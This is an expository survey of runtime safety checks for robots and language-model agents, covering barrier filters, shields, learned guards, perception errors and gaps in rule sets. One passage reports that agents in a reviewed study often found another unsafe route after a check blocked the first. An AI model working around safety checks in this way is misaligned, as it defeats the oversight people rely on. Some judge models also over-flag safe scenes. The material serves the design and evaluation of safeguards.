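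Here is an invented example in one dimension. A gripper moves straight toward a glass jar at speed $u$, and it has to stay 5 centimetres away. If $d$ is the distance in metres, then $h = d - 0.05$ and $\dot h = -u$. With $\alpha(h) = 2h$, the condition becomes $u \le 2(d - 0.05)$, and the solution of the quadratic program is

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \min\big(u_{\text{model}},\ 2(d - 0.05)\big).$$

Suppose the model keeps commanding 0.4 metres per second:

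| Distance to the jar | $h$ | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cm | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 cm | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 cm | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 7 cm | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 cm | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 (backs away) |

The filter starts slowing the gripper 25 centimetres from the jar. From there $h$ halves about every third of a second and never quite reaches zero. A larger multiplier delays the slowdown, so with $10h$ instead of $2h$ it begins 9 centimetres away. But a real controller updates in steps, and at 20 updates a second, a multiplier above 20 could carry the gripper past the margin in a single step.

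The example also assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. A real arm has mass. If its hardest braking is 1 metre per second squared, a gripper moving at 0.4 metres per second needs 8 centimetres to stop. At 10 centimetres from the jar it still has twice the required clearance, yet it will come to rest 2 centimetres away whatever the filter does. A better barrier function subtracts the stopping distance:

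$$h = d - 0.05 - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the hardest braking. It gives −0.03 for this state, so a filter that uses it would have slowed the gripper earlier. Ames and colleagues describe the general recipe. Choose an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking hard, and let $h$ be the smallest clearance that the manoeuvre would reach from the current state. This is the continuous counterpart of a shield's winning region, because $h$ stays positive only while a safe way out remains. Calculating it numerically becomes hard as the number of joints and speeds in the state grows.

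A limit on the pan's tilt fits this scheme well, but a check for a slipping grip doesn't, because whether the pan slides depends on friction, grip force and how the soup shifts. Someone would have to write a formula covering all three, and the robot would have to measure every term in it.

### AEGIS, a barrier filter on a learned robot model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter of this kind, named AEGIS, for vision-language-action models. They attached it to $\pi_{0.5}$, an existing model that outputs gripper velocities, and didn't retrain the model. The mathematics needs the obstacle's position and shape, which a camera image doesn't directly supply, so AEGIS first works them out:

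1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. A program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the points. The gripper has an ellipsoid of its own.
4. The barrier function measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the quadratic program adjusts the velocity.

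The first step keeps the filter from treating the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up as an obstacle. It also makes the filter depend on a learned model's prediction of what matters in the scene.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in 1,600 episodes across 16 simulated tasks, with everyday objects placed beside the target or in the robot's path. With the gripper free to move and rotate, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions in 17.1 percent of episodes on its own and 68.9 percent with AEGIS. Task completion also rose, from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over objects that then hid its target.

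On the group of longest tasks, however, completion fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent. Hu and colleagues observed that when the filter edits commands, the resulting detour can take the arm to positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the model's commands become erratic.

The theorem guarantees that the gripper never hits the obstacle if perception is accurate and the ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. Yet 31 percent of episodes had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these to the system identifying the wrong object, locating it wrongly, or fitting an ellipsoid that was too small. One processing step discards the farthest fifth of the points as likely noise, which could easily cut off a jug's handle. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit things. The team presents a video of two tasks on a physical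 arm, in which AEGIS avoided obstacles that $\pi_{0.5}$ ran into.

Li and colleagues run AEGIS in the fast control loop, where its calculation takes only 0.36 milliseconds per step. That is too short to include a call to a large vision-language model, so AEGIS would miss a new obstacle that appears between two calls.

### Predicting drops and spills from images

There is no convenient formula for soup spilling from a pan, but people can recognize a spill by sight. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use this ability to build a "latent safety filter". The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$ (the latent state) and predicts how $z$ will change after an action. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labeled images, outputs a negative value when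 the state shows a failure such as spilled sweets.

By the time the classifier sees a spill, it is too late. If the robot yanks up the bottom of an open bag, the contents may be certain to fall out well before any of them have. The filter therefore learns a second function, which satisfies

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The value $V(z)$ is negative if the state is already a failure, or if even the best action leads to a state with a negative value. When the robot is about to enter such a state, the filter replaces its action with the one that keeps $V$ highest. A shield's calculation has the same structure, but here no one can list the states (in one test $z$ has 544 numbers), so reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates the answer.

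In tests, the filter reduced failures by 63.6 percent compared with an unfiltered robot trained by imitation. On a physical arm, it let a human operator grasp and pull a bag of Skittles freely but corrected movements that would have spilled them. Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution would offer assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The world model also needs training data with varied behaviour, which in practice includes some spills.

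A similar filter can work from text. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, describes ReGuard, a small language model trained to protect other language models that steer a simulated car using written descriptions of the road. ReGuard learned a monitor and a recovery policy from the outcomes of actions over many later steps. When it drove by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. The monitor had almost no false alarms, but it missed 44 percent of the actions after which the recovery policy failed to keep the car safe.

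Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next step would cause a crash. Pairing it with a recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor warned too late for the car to avoid the obstacle. Both filters need training data about outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues call the lack of reliable simulators an open problem in many domains.

### WAtcher's guard and a collision check on the same tasks

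Most evaluations compare a new check only with weaker versions of itself. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it also tests a geometric collision check on the same robot tasks as its learned guard.

Their robot runs on a world-action model, which generates commands and predicts video of what will follow. At each decision it proposes a chunk of 16 commands, about one second of movement. Before the robot moves, the model's video component predicts how the scene would look at the end of that chunk. A separate small network, Safe-Guard, reads the current camera views, the predicted ones, the robot's joint positions and the commands. It gives each command $k$ a risk score $r_k$ and the chunk as a whole a score $r_{\text{whole}}$, and takes the highest:

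$$\rho = \max\big(\max_k r_k,\ r_{\text{whole}}\big).$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold, the robot executes the chunk. Otherwise it retreats a short way and the model proposes another chunk (a later section covers recovery). The whole check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that takes 92.

To train the guard, Shan and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table or loosening the grip slightly while the robot carried something. They executed the altered commands, mostly in simulation, and recorded what happened. A chunk counts as risky only if the recording shows an event such as an unintended contact or a fall, however dangerous the chunk looked beforehand. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, of which 7,392 were risky. About 1,550 of the risky examples involve a gradual slip or unstable carrying, similar to the sliding pan.

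The rival collision check, which Shan and colleagues call an analytic layer, calculates the volume that the arm would sweep through and rejects the chunk if this comes too close to an object. It also enforces limits on joint positions and speeds. It has privileged geometry, meaning that the simulator gives it the exact shape and position of everything. Both checks faced the same 400 trials, 100 for each of four tasks: sorting blocks by size, passing an object between two arms, hanging up a mug and stacking two blocks. Shan and colleagues classified each hazardous trial by its first event, either a contact or a loss of support, in which an object slips, drops or tips over:

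| Check | Hazardous trials | Contact | Loss of support | Tasks completed | Chunks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 52 | 56 | 78.5% | none |
| Collision check | 60 | 11 | 49 | 79.3% | 6.8% |
| Learned guard | 39 | 14 | 25 | 81.8% | 6.7% |
| Learned guard without predicted images | 65 | 22 | 43 | 79.8% | 6.7% |
| Either may reject | 36 | 9 | 27 | 81.5% | 6.7% |

The collision check prevented most contacts but few losses of support. The learned guard prevented almost as many contacts and more than halved the losses of support. Geometry shows where a mug will be but not whether the gripper is holding it firmly. On a separate set of labelled chunks, a simpler version of the collision check scored 90.2 percent on contacts and 51.3 percent on losses of support, where guessing would score 50 percent.

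Much of the guard's advantage comes from the predicted images. Without them, 43 losses of support remained instead of 25. The images need to show the result of the specific commands under review. When the guard used video from the model's ordinary planning instead, 37 losses remained.

Letting either check reject a chunk gave the lowest total, 36, but that is three fewer trials than with the learned guard alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Shan and colleagues had to make the learned guard more permissive in the combination to keep the number of rejections equal, which may explain why losses of support rose slightly.

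Equal rejection rates matter because every rejection makes the robot retreat, and frequent retreats prevent some accidents even when the wrong chunks are rejected. Shan and colleagues measured this effect by rejecting chunks at random. In a smaller set of 80 trials with varied scenes, 27.5 percent of trials were hazardous with no check, 25.0 percent with random rejection and 10.0 percent with the guard, so most of the guard's benefit comes from its choice of chunks. A perfect detector, which rejected exactly the chunks that would cause a hazard, reduced the rate to 3.8 percent.

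Since all versions ran from the same 400 starting conditions, the study is good evidence that, on these tasks, the learned guard prevented drops that a collision check allowed. It can't establish that formal checks in general miss drops, because this collision check had no rule about grip force and rejected whole chunks, whereas a barrier function would have adjusted individual commands. The collision check had an advantage on contacts because it used exact geometry, which no household robot has. The learned guard had an advantage too, because the same rules labelled its training data and counted hazards in the trials. Counting only the first event may also make the collision check look worse, since a trial in which it prevented a contact could still end with a drop. The same team designed the guard, the data and the test.

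Most of the guard's alarms were false. The robot proposed 9,936 chunks in these trials, and 178 of them were hazardous. The guard rejected 146 of the hazardous chunks and 520 safe ones, so it missed 18 percent of the hazards and only 22 percent of its alarms were correct. It rejected just 5.3 percent of the safe chunks, but there were so many more of these that false alarms outnumbered correct ones. The false alarms are tolerable because each one only makes the robot retreat for a second or two, but they would be much less tolerable if each one called a person.

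Of the 39 remaining hazardous trials, the guard simply missed 22. In another 12, it accepted a chunk that led to an accident after the chunk's one-second window, such as a block placed so badly that it later tipped over. Nakamura and colleagues' value function is meant to address this problem by accounting for everything that may follow. The short window also prevents the guard from catching the kitchen's other hazards, since a forgotten burner, a knife left on a low table and a fork in the microwave cause no contact or fall within the next second.

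### Frontier models as judges of motion

Shan and colleagues also asked ten general-purpose models to judge 300 chunks, 100 of them hazardous. The models received the camera views, the robot's state and the commands, with an explanation of what each number means, but no examples. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe chunks accepted, so guessing scores 50 percent. Here are the best three models, one of the most cautious about raising alarms, and the trained guard:

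| Judge | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 29% | 25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27% | 28% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 33% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 8.5% | 63.3% |
| Safe-Guard | 6% | 5% | 94.5% |

(Safe-Guard's row is its selected version, and the average over three training runs was 94.2 percent.) In the previous section, Gemini 3 Pro missed less than 1 percent of dangerous actions when they were written in words and it had an accurate description of the room. Numerical commands are much harder to judge. Seven of the ten models scored above 88 percent on collisions when the numbers were gripper movements. When the numbers were joint angles for two arms, most models caught no more than 5 of 17 collisions, presumably because finding the gripper's path from joint angles takes a geometric calculation.

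Some questions showed a robot cutting a vegetable beside a person, and only the position of the person's hand varied. Eight models caught all seven cases in which the knife would reach the hand, but five of them also flagged all 14 safe cases, and two more flagged at least 12. These seven models were evidently reacting to any knife near a person. The eighth, Gemini 4 Argon, flagged only two safe cases. Safe-Guard made no errors, though there were only 21 questions and its training included similar scenes.

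Results improved when Shan and colleagues gave the three strongest models the predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and one example of each category. GPT-6-Astra then reached 81.0 percent, missing 14 percent of hazards and raising false alarms on 24 percent of safe chunks. A typical answer took 21 to 48 seconds, depending on the model, which is too slow to check each second of movement.

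The comparison favors Safe-Guard, which was trained on thousands of examples of the kinds of accident in the test. An open 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on the same data averaged 91.1 percent on the same questions. Most of the gap between the frontier models and Safe-Guard therefore seems to come from training on recorded accidents, and only a little from Safe-Guard's design.

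### New tasks and a real robot

The guard's advantage shrinks on tasks it was not trained on. Its balanced accuracy fell from 92.1 percent on new scenes of familiar tasks to 75.9 percent on four new tasks. On 200 chunks from the new tasks, an earlier version of the guard scored 77.0 percent and GPT-6-Astra with the richer inputs scored 74.4 percent. GPT-6-Astra caught 43 of the 57 hazards, compared with the guard's 36, but it flagged 27 percent of the safe chunks, three times the guard's rate.

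The guard reduced hazardous trials from 29.8 to 17.3 percent on the new tasks, and the same version reduced them from 27.0 to 10.8 percent on familiar tasks. When Shan and colleagues removed one kind of accident at a time from the training data and tested the guard on it, the guard caught 61.3 percent on average. Gradual slips were among the hardest to catch, and it caught 44 percent of them. A guard trained without examples of sliding pans would therefore probably miss more than half of them.

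The last tests used a physical robot arm in three staged situations: a bottle stood in its path, a cup stood near the edge of the table, or the team altered a command so that the gripper would hit the table. Each had 20 layouts. Two observers who did not know which check was active counted the accidents from video and a force sensor's log:

| Check | Hazards in 60 runs | False alarms in 60 runs without the staged hazard |
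|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | not applicable |
| Collision check with a depth camera | 19 | 9 |
| Learned guard without predicted images | 13 | 4 |
| Learned guard | 6 | 3 |

The collision check now had to rely on one camera's view, and it left 19 hazards even though all three situations involve the gripper or a held object hitting something. This result better reflects how well geometric checks work outside a simulator. The guard needed 258 examples from the physical robot, with human-verified labels. It left 23 hazards when trained on those examples alone and 25 when trained only in simulation.

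The guard hardly affected performance in ordinary tasks on the same arm, which succeeded in 148 of 200 trials with the guard and 151 without it. The predicted images were useful even though the guard reads one from a full second ahead, and on real footage they blur badly beyond about 0.3 seconds. None of the staged situations tested whether the guard can stop a load from slipping out of the gripper, so the evidence for the pan of soup still comes from simulation.

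## What a formal guarantee assumes and what the rules leave out

The collisions that the barrier filter AEGIS failed to prevent did not contradict its theorem, which assumes accurate perception. Every formal check is exposed to failures like this, because the argument "the shield has a correctness proof, so the robot is safe" rests on four premises that the proof does not establish:

1. The check receives the true state of the kitchen.
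2. The model includes everything that can happen there.
3. The robot's commands have the effects that the model predicts.
4. The rules cover every harm that matters.

The proof shows that the robot never breaks its rules if the state, the model and the commands are as assumed. The robot is safe only if the rules are also complete. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and describes weaknesses at every stage: rules can misstate what people meant, verification can rely on an inaccurate model, and blocking single actions can leave the task as a whole unsafe. The runtime monitors in the review gave guarantees only for single steps or short sequences.

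### Errors in perception

Suppose an engineer has thought of the knife and written a correct rule: block putting an object down if the object is sharp, the surface is low and a child is near it. The rule fires only if all three predicates come out true. If the robot's detectors get each one right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the rule fires in

$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

or about 73 percent of the dangerous cases, and misses the other 27 percent. Dropping the assumption of independence changes this only within limits. If all three detectors fail on the same images, perhaps because the room is dark, the rule fires in 90 percent of cases. If no two of them ever fail together, it fires in 70 percent.

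The same detectors cause fewer false alarms. When the child is in another room but the other two predicates are true, the rule fires only if one detector wrongly reports a child and the other two are right, which happens in $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 8.1 percent of cases. By contrast, a rule that lets the robot act only when three safe facts are all true would, with the same detectors, block 27 percent of safe actions and let through 8.1 percent of the actions for which exactly one fact is false.

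Ninety percent is a realistic figure for detector accuracy in a household. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) used vision-language models as detectors for a classical planner, turning each predicate into a yes-or-no question about the camera image, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl. With coloured blocks on a table, the stronger models were nearly perfect on predicates such as "left of" and "on". In a simulated home, even the strongest stayed below 90 percent on "next to", "open" and "reachable".

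An episode can require up to 120 of these answers, and a single wrong one can ruin the plan. If each answer were 99 percent accurate and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in about 30 percent of episodes. Planners that relied on the answers completed 5 percent of the household tasks, even though the simulator gave them facts from outside the camera's view. Models that chose actions directly from the images completed 34 percent. On the block tasks, where perception was reliable, the planners completed 46 percent and the models choosing actions directly completed 9 percent. These are averages over five open models, and newer ones are probably more accurate.

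Average accuracy can hide a predicate that a model often misjudges. *SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that, in a test with a physical arm, a vision-language model judged four of six predicates correctly every time and the other two only 60 percent of the time. A safety rule that depends on one of those two is unreliable however good the others are, so engineers need to test each predicate separately.

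The rule can also fail when no detector has made a mistake. Classical planners use the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact not listed as true as false. If a fork is behind the closed door of the microwave and nobody has looked, "metal is in the microwave" is not on the list, so the planner treats it as false and the microwave starts. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds another case, in which the robot notices a hazard but assigns it to the wrong object. For example, it may see the fork but record it as being in the toaster oven next to the microwave.

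One remedy, used in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), is to put each question to the model in five wordings and take the majority answer. If the five answers were independent and each was right 90 percent of the time, the majority would be right 99 percent of the time, and the three-predicate rule would fire in 97 percent of dangerous cases. But the same model answers all five questions from the same image, so rewording can't reveal a fork that is out of view. When the answers agree, the system therefore also has the model judge whether the view is good enough, and if it isn't, the system looks for a better viewpoint.

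Another remedy is to let the detector report several possibilities. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes a classifier output a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. Engineers run the classifier on images whose true states they know and adjust it until the set contains the true state in a chosen share of cases, such as 95 percent. The shield then permits an action only if it would permit it in every state in the set $C$:

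$$\text{permitted}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \text{permitted}(s).$$

If the set includes both "fork inside" and "plastic spoon inside", the robot may not start the microwave.

Scarbro and colleagues tested this in simulation with a small wheeled robot, standing in for an aeroplane, that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. The new shield generally made failures less likely than a shield that trusted the classifier's best guess. But larger sets leave fewer actions that are safe in every state, and when there are none, the robot is stuck. With 95 percent coverage, the robot got stuck rarely enough that it was more likely to complete a run than with the ordinary shield, but with 99 percent or more, it got stuck so often that it was less likely to complete one.

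Coverage of 95 percent is an average over all images, so a classifier can achieve it and still fail on rare dangerous scenes. If one microwave in a thousand contains a fork, a classifier whose prediction sets omit only the fork still has 99.9 percent coverage. The images used for adjustment must also resemble those the robot sees later, but the shield changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. For this reason, Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee under imperfect perception to future work.

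The formal guarantee is a theorem about a robot with perfect perception. If the shield permits a risk of $\lambda$ at each step and the robot never gets stuck, the probability of an accident within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. This guarantee is very weak even at the strictest setting tested, $\lambda = 0.1$, where the limit is 96 percent after 30 steps.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) proves a guarantee for agents with imperfect perception. The guarantee holds only if the detector's true error rates lie within a range estimated from data, and it can weaken quickly as the number of steps grows.

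### Events outside the model

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), which tested shields in a driving simulator, explains that when an event occurs that the model doesn't include, the shield has to respond to a situation its calculation treated as unreachable. In the stove game from the section on shields, a guest lighting the burner would be such an event if the model didn't include guests.

The usual remedy is a more pessimistic model. In the driving simulator, a rather conservative model matched reality most of the time, which was enough to enforce the rules in the experiments. But someone has to adjust such a model by hand for each application, and allowing for delayed sensor readings made the shield even more cautious. *Towards Responsible AI* questions whether shields that must rule out every possible violation are practical for driving.

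Data can narrow the doubt about what may happen, but slowly. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a confidence interval whose upper end, for an event that has not occurred in $N$ trials, is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/N}$$

at 95 percent confidence. For a pan that has never slipped in 20,000 trials, this comes to 0.00018, or one slip in about 5,400 trips. A robot that carries a pan three times a day makes that many trips in five years. (A shield that relies on many such intervals at once needs each of them to be wider.)

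The model can also change during operation. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a shield that revises its specification when the environment violates the assumptions. The program then computes a new shield and reports which assumptions or guarantees it weakened. Weakening an assumption prepares the robot for more events, but weakening a guarantee permits something the engineers had forbidden, so a person should approve any such change to a safety rule. The repair also happens too late to help with the event that prompted it.

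### Commands that go wrong

Merler and colleagues note that planners typically assume the robot's lower layers achieve every effect of an action perfectly. In the stove game, turning the knob always puts the burner out. A real gripper can slip off the knob. If the monitor updates its automaton from the command alone, it then records the burner as off while the flame is still burning.

The simplest remedy is to check the scene after each action. In *ViPlan*, the planner queries the vision-language model to check whether the expected effects have occurred. If an answer doesn't match, it checks every visible predicate again, because a failed action may have changed other things, for instance by knocking over a second bowl. This keeps the record accurate, but it can't undo a spill.

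A shield can prepare for failed commands if its model includes them. Suppose turning the knob can fail, but never twice in a row. The shield then requires the robot to make its first attempt one step earlier, with two steps left before the limit, so that it has time for a second. If the turn can fail any number of times in a row, the robot can't be sure of putting out the burner in time, so the shield forbids lighting it. A probabilistic shield avoids this deadlock by taking into account how likely failures are. In the taxiway model of Scarbro and colleagues, for example, each steering command has a small probability of sending the robot the wrong way because of wind or a faulty actuator.

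A command can also work exactly as modelled and still leave the robot in danger. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a formally verified component that stops a nuclear inspection robot when it gets too close to an obstacle, but warns that the robot may stop in a hazardous place. The verification covers only the requirement to stop near obstacles, and a nuclear site has many other dangers.

### Why the list of conditions never ends

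In a 1980 paper, John McCarthy described the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowing boat, a person needs oars and rowlocks. These must also be unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can keep adding conditions. McCarthy proposed that a program assume the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has, and withdraw its conclusion that the boat can be used if it learns of another.

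This works well when the question is whether an action will succeed, because a failure shows the robot that its assumption was wrong. The robot gets no such signal when a safety condition is missing, like the one about the fork.

The conditions for putting down a knife safely are just as open-ended. There should be no child within reach, no dog that jumps up at tables, no cloth that somebody is about to pull away, and nobody about to lean on that spot. Each condition is obvious once someone mentions it. The conditions also have exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions. For example, a child behind a locked gate is not within reach, unless the child can open the gate.

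Ma and colleagues point out that rules stay the same while engineers update the model and add new tools, so even rules that suited the robot when it was delivered gradually start to miss dangers or block harmless work.

### Six faults in a set of rules

Rules can be wrong as well as incomplete. The faults differ in their effects and in how easily someone can find them:

| Fault | Example in the kitchen | Usual effect |
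|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule covers where a knife may go | Misses |
| Missing predicate | The rule exists, but no detector recognizes children | Misses |
| Wrong scope | The fork rule applies to "turn on" but not to "+30 seconds" | Misses, or false alarms if the scope is too wide |
| Reversed rule | The microwave may start only if metal is inside | Misses and false alarms |
| Excessive strictness | The robot may not touch a knife while a child is at home | False alarms |
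| Conflict | Knives belong in the drawer, but the drawer must stay shut while a child is in the room | No permitted way to finish the task |

**Missing rules and predicates.** *LabGuard*, which turns laboratory rules into monitors, was tested on 70 unsafe scenarios. Monitors built from correct, human-checked versions of the rules caught 54 and missed the other 16, which needed a kind of monitor that the system doesn't have, such as one that tracks the heat given off by a reaction. Ma and colleagues repair rules automatically using labelled accidents, but their method can only recombine an existing stock of 16 to 24 predicates per domain, so it can't produce the rule about the knife without a predicate for children.

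A rule can be both too broad and too narrow. In a software example from Ma and colleagues, a rule that flags every network call raises false alarms on nine harmless scripts that download software packages, but misses a script that steals passwords because it reaches the network through a second program. Planners can find such gaps by trial and error. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, agents often found another unsafe route after a check had blocked the first.

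**Reversed rules.** This fault is easier to commit than it sounds, because AgentSpec rules and PDDL preconditions state opposite conditions. An engineer who copies "metal inside" from an AgentSpec rule into a precondition and forgets the "not" gets a robot that refuses to heat soup unless there is a fork in the microwave. (A language model that translates rules from English can make the same mistake, as the next section explains.)

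The expert-written rules that Ma and colleagues tested were too lenient for household robots and too strict for agents that run computer code. On traces held back for testing, the rules for code agents missed only one of 38 unsafe traces, but 31 of their 68 alarms were false. Experts can evidently err in either direction, and without labelled traces they may not notice which way they have erred.

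Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried to work out the rules behind a test for customer-management software and found two test cases that conflict. One requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified in light of recent discussions. The other requires it to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both.

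A program can find some conflicts between rules before the robot starts. If two rules can't both be kept, the starting state is outside the shield's winning region, and the program reports that no shield exists. Reversed and overly strict rules usually show up within a few days, because they stop the robot from doing ordinary work. Missing rules and predicates are the hardest to find, because the robot appears to work normally until someone gets hurt.

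### Allowing or forbidding by default

Every check must also either permit actions that no rule mentions (default-allow) or block them (default-deny). The AgentSpec rules that Ma and colleagues tested are default-allow, because a trace counts as unsafe only if at least one rule fires.

With default-allow, the robot may put the knife on the low table beside the child, because no rule mentions low tables. With default-deny, the engineer lists the places where a knife may go, such as the knife block, the drawer and the cutting board. The check then blocks the robot from putting the knife on the low table, which isn't on the list, even though the engineer never thought about children. AgentSpec's rule for pouring also uses default-deny, with a list of things that may get wet.

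When somebody then asks the robot to lay the table for dinner, the check blocks every knife, so the engineer adds the dining table to the list. The next evening the child is sitting at the table, and the robot puts a steak knife within reach. The permission was correct for the dinner the engineer had in mind, but it lacked a condition. The qualification problem applies to permissions as well as prohibitions.

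Default-deny therefore protects against only some oversights. If the engineer forgets a place or an object, the robot refuses a harmless action, whereas under default-allow it might have performed a dangerous one. If the engineer forgets a condition on something the list permits, neither policy blocks the unsafe action.

The same choice arises for facts the robot doesn't have. If nobody has looked inside the microwave, a rule that blocks it when "metal inside" is true lets it start, while a rule that requires "the robot has looked inside and found no metal" blocks it. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) applies the stricter approach to space. At each step, its shield treats everything the robot can't observe as unsafe and keeps the robot inside the region it can observe. If the model is right, this guarantees safety with no time limit. A kitchen robot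 using the same approach would treat every closed container as dangerous until it had looked inside, which is sensible for a microwave but far too cautious for a sugar bowl.

Engineers can mix the two policies, with default-deny for blades, heat and cleaning chemicals and default-allow for spoons and towels. The robot then has to recognize which group an object is in, and default-deny should apply to anything it doesn't recognize. Actions that the check blocks only because no rule mentions them are good candidates for review by a person or a model, which the section on combined systems discusses.

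Software sometimes sets a default that nobody chose. The compiler in *LabGuard* rejects any rule it can't turn into a monitor. This is better than running a faulty monitor, but unless somebody deals with the rejected rule, the robot may do whatever the rule was meant to prevent.

### Measuring coverage

Nobody has a full list of dangers, so it is hard to measure what share of them a set of rules covers. The available methods each compare the rules with some substitute for that list.

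The easiest substitute is a written policy. *Soteria* (2026), a system for software agents, includes a manual check in which people go through the policy clause by clause and confirm that every enforceable clause that restricts changes corresponds to at least one formal specification. This catches clauses that were omitted from the code, but it can't reveal dangers that the policy itself leaves out.

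A set of test scenarios is another substitute. The correct rules in *LabGuard* cover 54 of 70 unsafe scenarios, or 77 percent. This result is useful because it separates badly translated rules from missing kinds of monitor, but the percentage depends on who wrote the scenarios. If the same people write the rules and the tests, they will overlook the same dangers in both. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes a similar limit in IS-Bench, a household safety benchmark whose meaning of "safe" applies only to its own tasks and simulator.

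Engineers can also identify dangers systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method for examining how each action a system can take could lead to harm. Hong and colleagues ran an automated version for an assistant that handles medical records and obtained 5,138 candidate requirements. These were too many to review, so they continued with a random sample of 4 percent. The method produces a far longer list than brainstorming would, but it can still miss dangers.

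Two lists can give an idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software inspectors have used the same calculation for undiscovered bugs, and it could be applied to household hazards. Suppose one team lists 40 hazards in a kitchen, another team working separately lists 30, and 20 hazards are on both lists. The estimated total is

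$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

Together the teams have found 50 hazards, so by this estimate about ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will have thought of the obvious hazards, which makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance.

### How many requirements can become rules

Hong and colleagues measured how many existing requirements a program can enforce. They began with 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents that use software tools. Of these, 61 percent gave the agent no explicit safety requirements, and another 24 percent stated only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven had requirements precise enough to check whether an agent had met them.

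They then examined three sets of requirements in detail. Two came from benchmarks, one for an airline's customer service agent and the other for a voice assistant in a car. For the medical records assistant, they generated a policy with language models, partly from the hazard analysis. They counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary program code could guarantee it:

| Agent | Enforceable requirements | Share |
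|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| Total | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Most of the enforceable requirements needed only a simple check before a tool runs, such as checking that the customer who wants to cancel a ticket owns it. Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or tracking of where information flows.

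Code could not enforce four kinds of requirements: rules about tone, rules against making things up, instructions to follow a procedure in a certain order, and rules that need common sense to interpret. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program has no definition of an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest an enforceable substitute, blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is precise, but it denies compensation to a customer who writes "I want my money back". Engineers face the same choice with "keep knives out of the child's reach". They could require every knife to be at least 1.5 metres above the floor, but that would rule out most kitchen drawers and still fail if the child climbed on a chair.

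When the agents had the requirements only in their prompts, they broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20 to 78 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Adding checks in code made such violations impossible by construction, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59 to 72 percent as the voice assistant and from 68 to 70 percent as the airline's agent, although the second difference could easily be chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped, because an agent that learns why a check blocked its action can try something else.

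The 74 percent figure is a share of the requirements already written down. It doesn't measure how many possible harms those requirements miss. The share varied widely between the three agents and was lowest for the only policy that people had not written.

All three agents are software, and the literature search excluded papers on robots. The share is probably lower in a kitchen. A program can look up who owns a ticket in a database, but a robot has to judge from camera images whether a child is near the table, with the error rates described above. Rules about sequences, such as the one for the burner, are also likely to make up more than five in 93 of the rules for physical work.

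Blocking is also less effective for a robot than for a software agent. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) explains that a coding agent can work inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits the damage, but that no sandbox contains a physical action and many such actions can't be undone. Blocking an improper refund leaves the customer's account unchanged, but blocking a robot from leaving a lit stove doesn't turn off the burner.

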